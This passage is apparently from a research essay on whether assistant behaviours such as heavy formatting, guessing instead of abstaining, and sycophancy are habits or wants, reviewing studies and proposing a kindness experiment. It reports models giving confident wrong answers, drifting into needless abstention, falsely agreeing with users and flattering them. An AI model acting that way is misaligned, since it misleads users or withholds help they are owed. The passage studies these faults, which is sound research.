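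The direction of the drift varies. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B write essays on ten topics. The base model used 28 pieces of markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and lists), and the tuned model used five. Reward models also differ. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a reward model based on the older DeBERTa network picked the correct solution to school mathematics problems 83.7 per cent of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5 per cent when it was concise. Four other reward models did better when the correct solution was concise. An assistant's style thus depends on its developers' data and rewards, rather than on preference training as such.

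These results fit a habit well, since training can install a style that contributes little to the answer. They do not rule out a want, because a model that aimed to seem thorough would also write long answers. None of these experiments changed what the style did for the reader. Researchers could do that by telling an assistant that its answer will appear on a display that shows asterisks instead of bold type. An assistant that used bold type to help people find the main points would switch to something else, such as short paragraphs with clear first sentences, while one with a formatting habit would keep using asterisks. The message should describe the display without asking for plain text, because an assistant could drop the asterisks just to follow that instruction.

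### Answering when it should abstain

Responsiveness becomes a fault when a model does not know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers optimise them for tests that mark answers as either right or wrong. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

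Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and takes away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Simple right-or-wrong marking sets *t* to 0, so even a model that is only 20 per cent sure gains 0.2 points on average by guessing. With *t* at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points and the same guess loses 2.2 points on average. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the threshold in the instructions, so that a model can tell when a guess is worthwhile.

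Their argument shows what such tests favour, but only training experiments can show that scoring causes guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent of them and got 75 per cent wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 24 and 22 per cent. The comparison shows how much abstaining can reduce errors, but the models differ in more than how OpenAI scored them.

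*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changed the scoring so that Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for an error. The model had rarely abstained before this training. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2 per cent of the questions in PopQA, another factual test, mostly those it would otherwise have got wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. The model must therefore already have had some ability to recognise likely errors, which its earlier training had not led it to use.

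Rewards can also produce the opposite fault, too much abstaining. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" in training that compares several answers to the same question. If seven answers are wrong and score −1, and one abstains and scores 0, the abstention beats the average of −0.875, so training makes abstaining more likely. Since hard questions rarely produce a correct answer to reinforce, the model can drift towards abstaining every time, at which point the rewards stop varying and it learns nothing more.

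Neither result shows whether the learned behaviour is a habit or a want. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o abstained more often when it was less confident, even when it was given no threshold. It abstained half the time when its estimated chance of being right was about 77 per cent. So it was not just answering anything that looked like a question. But a system that wanted to score well, or to avoid misleading people, should also change its threshold when the consequences of mistakes become more or less serious.

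Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The prompts stated a threshold and gave credit for abstaining in proportion to it. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it.

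Abstention rates above 90 per cent had little room to rise, but abstention also barely changed in four other models that abstained on 38 to 66 per cent of questions. A lack of skill may explain part of this, because a model has to estimate its own chance of being right and compare that with the threshold. When Moon supplied the probability, one larger model, Qwen3-14B, used the threshold to some extent to decide whether to answer. When it had to judge its own answers, the same change in threshold raised its abstention by only 3.4 points. The model could make the comparison but seldom did so when judging its own answers. It may also have judged their reliability poorly.

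The clearest sign of habit came from a model that Moon had trained to abstain according to stated thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, it answered only 1 per cent of questions. When the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 90 per cent, although the penalty for mistakes had not changed. In the original models, the preference stage also raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 percentage points on average, while accuracy hardly changed.

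More capable models may behave differently. Moon describes a 2026 study by Kalai and others in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. This was a change in the right direction, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained. For the smaller models, answering looks mainly like a habit that depends on the wording of the prompt.

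Models also tend to answer questions that leave out something essential. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), the models sometimes asked for clarification, but in the 471 cases where they attempted an answer, they noted the gap or stated an assumption only 27 times. About three quarters of all their wrong answers contained no hedge. A person who wanted to help would usually ask for the missing detail first, such as which tower is meant when someone asks how tall "the tower" is.

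### Flattery and agreement

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the updated version of GPT-4o that had praised a user for feeling like a god and a prophet. The update may have strengthened a habit of praising people or a desire for their approval, but we can't tell which from the withdrawal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. However, as Shapira and colleagues point out, most of the evidence that preference training strengthens sycophancy is observational. It is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible.

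Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, separated flattery from agreement inside several models. They used questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, so ignorance could not explain a wrong answer. In their example, a user says that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model praises the user as brilliant and falsely agrees that the answer is 5. The researchers also included cases where the user was right, so that a model could agree without being sycophantic.

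Researchers calculated directions for false agreement, genuine agreement and praise in the same way as a persona vector. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly unrelated to both throughout. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model agree with false claims more often but had little effect on genuine agreement or praise. Each of the other two directions also mainly affected its own behaviour.

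Developers who reduce false agreement may therefore not reduce flattery. The result also counts against the idea that a single switch for pleasing the user produces both, but both could still come from the same motive. A salesman might compliment one customer's coat and agree with another's politics, both to make a sale, and suppressing the compliments would not stop the agreement. Qwen3-30B also almost never agreed with a false claim in these tests before the researchers steered it, so the steering is weak evidence about why an unsteered assistant would agree with one.

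False agreement may have several causes. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of early attention heads carries a user's stated opinion to the position where the model begins its answer, and that this opinion then biases which answer the model retrieves. When the user only asks "Are you sure?", different heads suppress the original correct answer. Separate heads for separate cues would be expected if the network had learned several habits, but a network that wanted approval would also need to process these messages differently, because only one of them includes the user's opinion.

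To find out whether a model's kindness serves the user's good, researchers need cases where being kind would lose the user's approval. Correcting a sum loses little approval, so Qwen3-30B's reliable corrections are weak evidence of concern for the user. Wang and colleagues' experiments on choosing between questions are evidence against such concern, since their models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers the user would not welcome. However, those models could choose another question, which an assistant cannot do once its user has asked for an opinion. These studies show that false agreement and flattery can be separated from kindness, but they do not show what kindness aims at.

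### An experiment on kindness

Moon could distinguish the effect of the wording from the effect of the stakes by varying them separately. A test of kindness could do the same with a user's approval and a user's welfare. Researchers would take a model that has trained on demonstrations but not on preferences, and set up three groups:

- a copy that they reward for kind answers;
- a copy that they train on the same questions for equally long, but reward for formal answers;
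- the starting model, with examples of the rewarded kind answers in its input.

The formal copy would show which changes come from training by reward in general. The starting model with examples is the "told copy" from the devaluation tests.

In the test, the model reads a log of a user's earlier conversations with the assistant, then a new message in which she writes that she is panicking about a presentation. Some of the assistant's earlier replies were sympathetic and others were plain and practical. For each reply, the log gives her star rating and the change in her stress over the next hour, as measured by her watch. Researchers would write four versions of the log, in which sympathy either raises or lowers her ratings and either reduces or increases her stress. Neither the user nor the log specifies a tone, so the model could not pass just by following instructions. The model receives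 no rewards during the test.

The main measure is the share of answers that use sympathetic language, according to judges who don't know which model or log produced them. The table gives illustrative predictions for the copy trained on kindness.

| What sympathy did in the log | Habit | Want for approval | Want for the user's calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ratings, less stress | 80% | 80% | 80% |
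| Higher ratings, more stress | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Lower ratings, less stress | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Lower ratings, more stress | 80% | 20% | 20% |

Real results would probably be mixed. If the four shares were 70, 50, 60 and 40 per cent, the two rows where sympathy calmed her would average 65 per cent and the other two 45 per cent, so the effect of stress would be 20 points. The effect of ratings would be 60 − 50 = 10 points, so the model would be responding twice as strongly to her stress as to her approval. With 1,000 conversations for each log, the standard error of either effect would be at most about 1.6 points, so an effect of 5 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

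A model that misread the log would look like it was acting out of habit. The researchers should therefore ask each model, in a separate conversation, to predict how a sympathetic reply would affect the user's rating and her stress. Ignoring these effects can be evidence of a habit only if the model predicts both correctly.

Comparing the three groups can help show where any want came from. If reinforcement builds a want for the user to be calm, the copy trained on kindness should respond more to her stress than either of the others. If training only selects a caring character that the network could already write, the starting model given examples should respond about as much as the copy trained on kindness. If the formal copy responds as much as the copy trained on kindness, rewarding kindness did not produce the effect.

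A model could still pass by applying a general rule, such as repeating whatever the log shows has worked. To make this less likely, the researchers would add a tool that books the user a rehearsal room and that none of the models used in training. The log would not mention rehearsals, but the user would say in passing that rehearsing always settles her nerves, though she hates being told to do it. A model motivated to make her calm should offer to book the room, even though she may give it fewer stars. A model motivated by approval should not offer, and a model with only a habit should give the usual sympathy. In a control version, she would say that the presentation has been cancelled, so there would be no reason to book a room.
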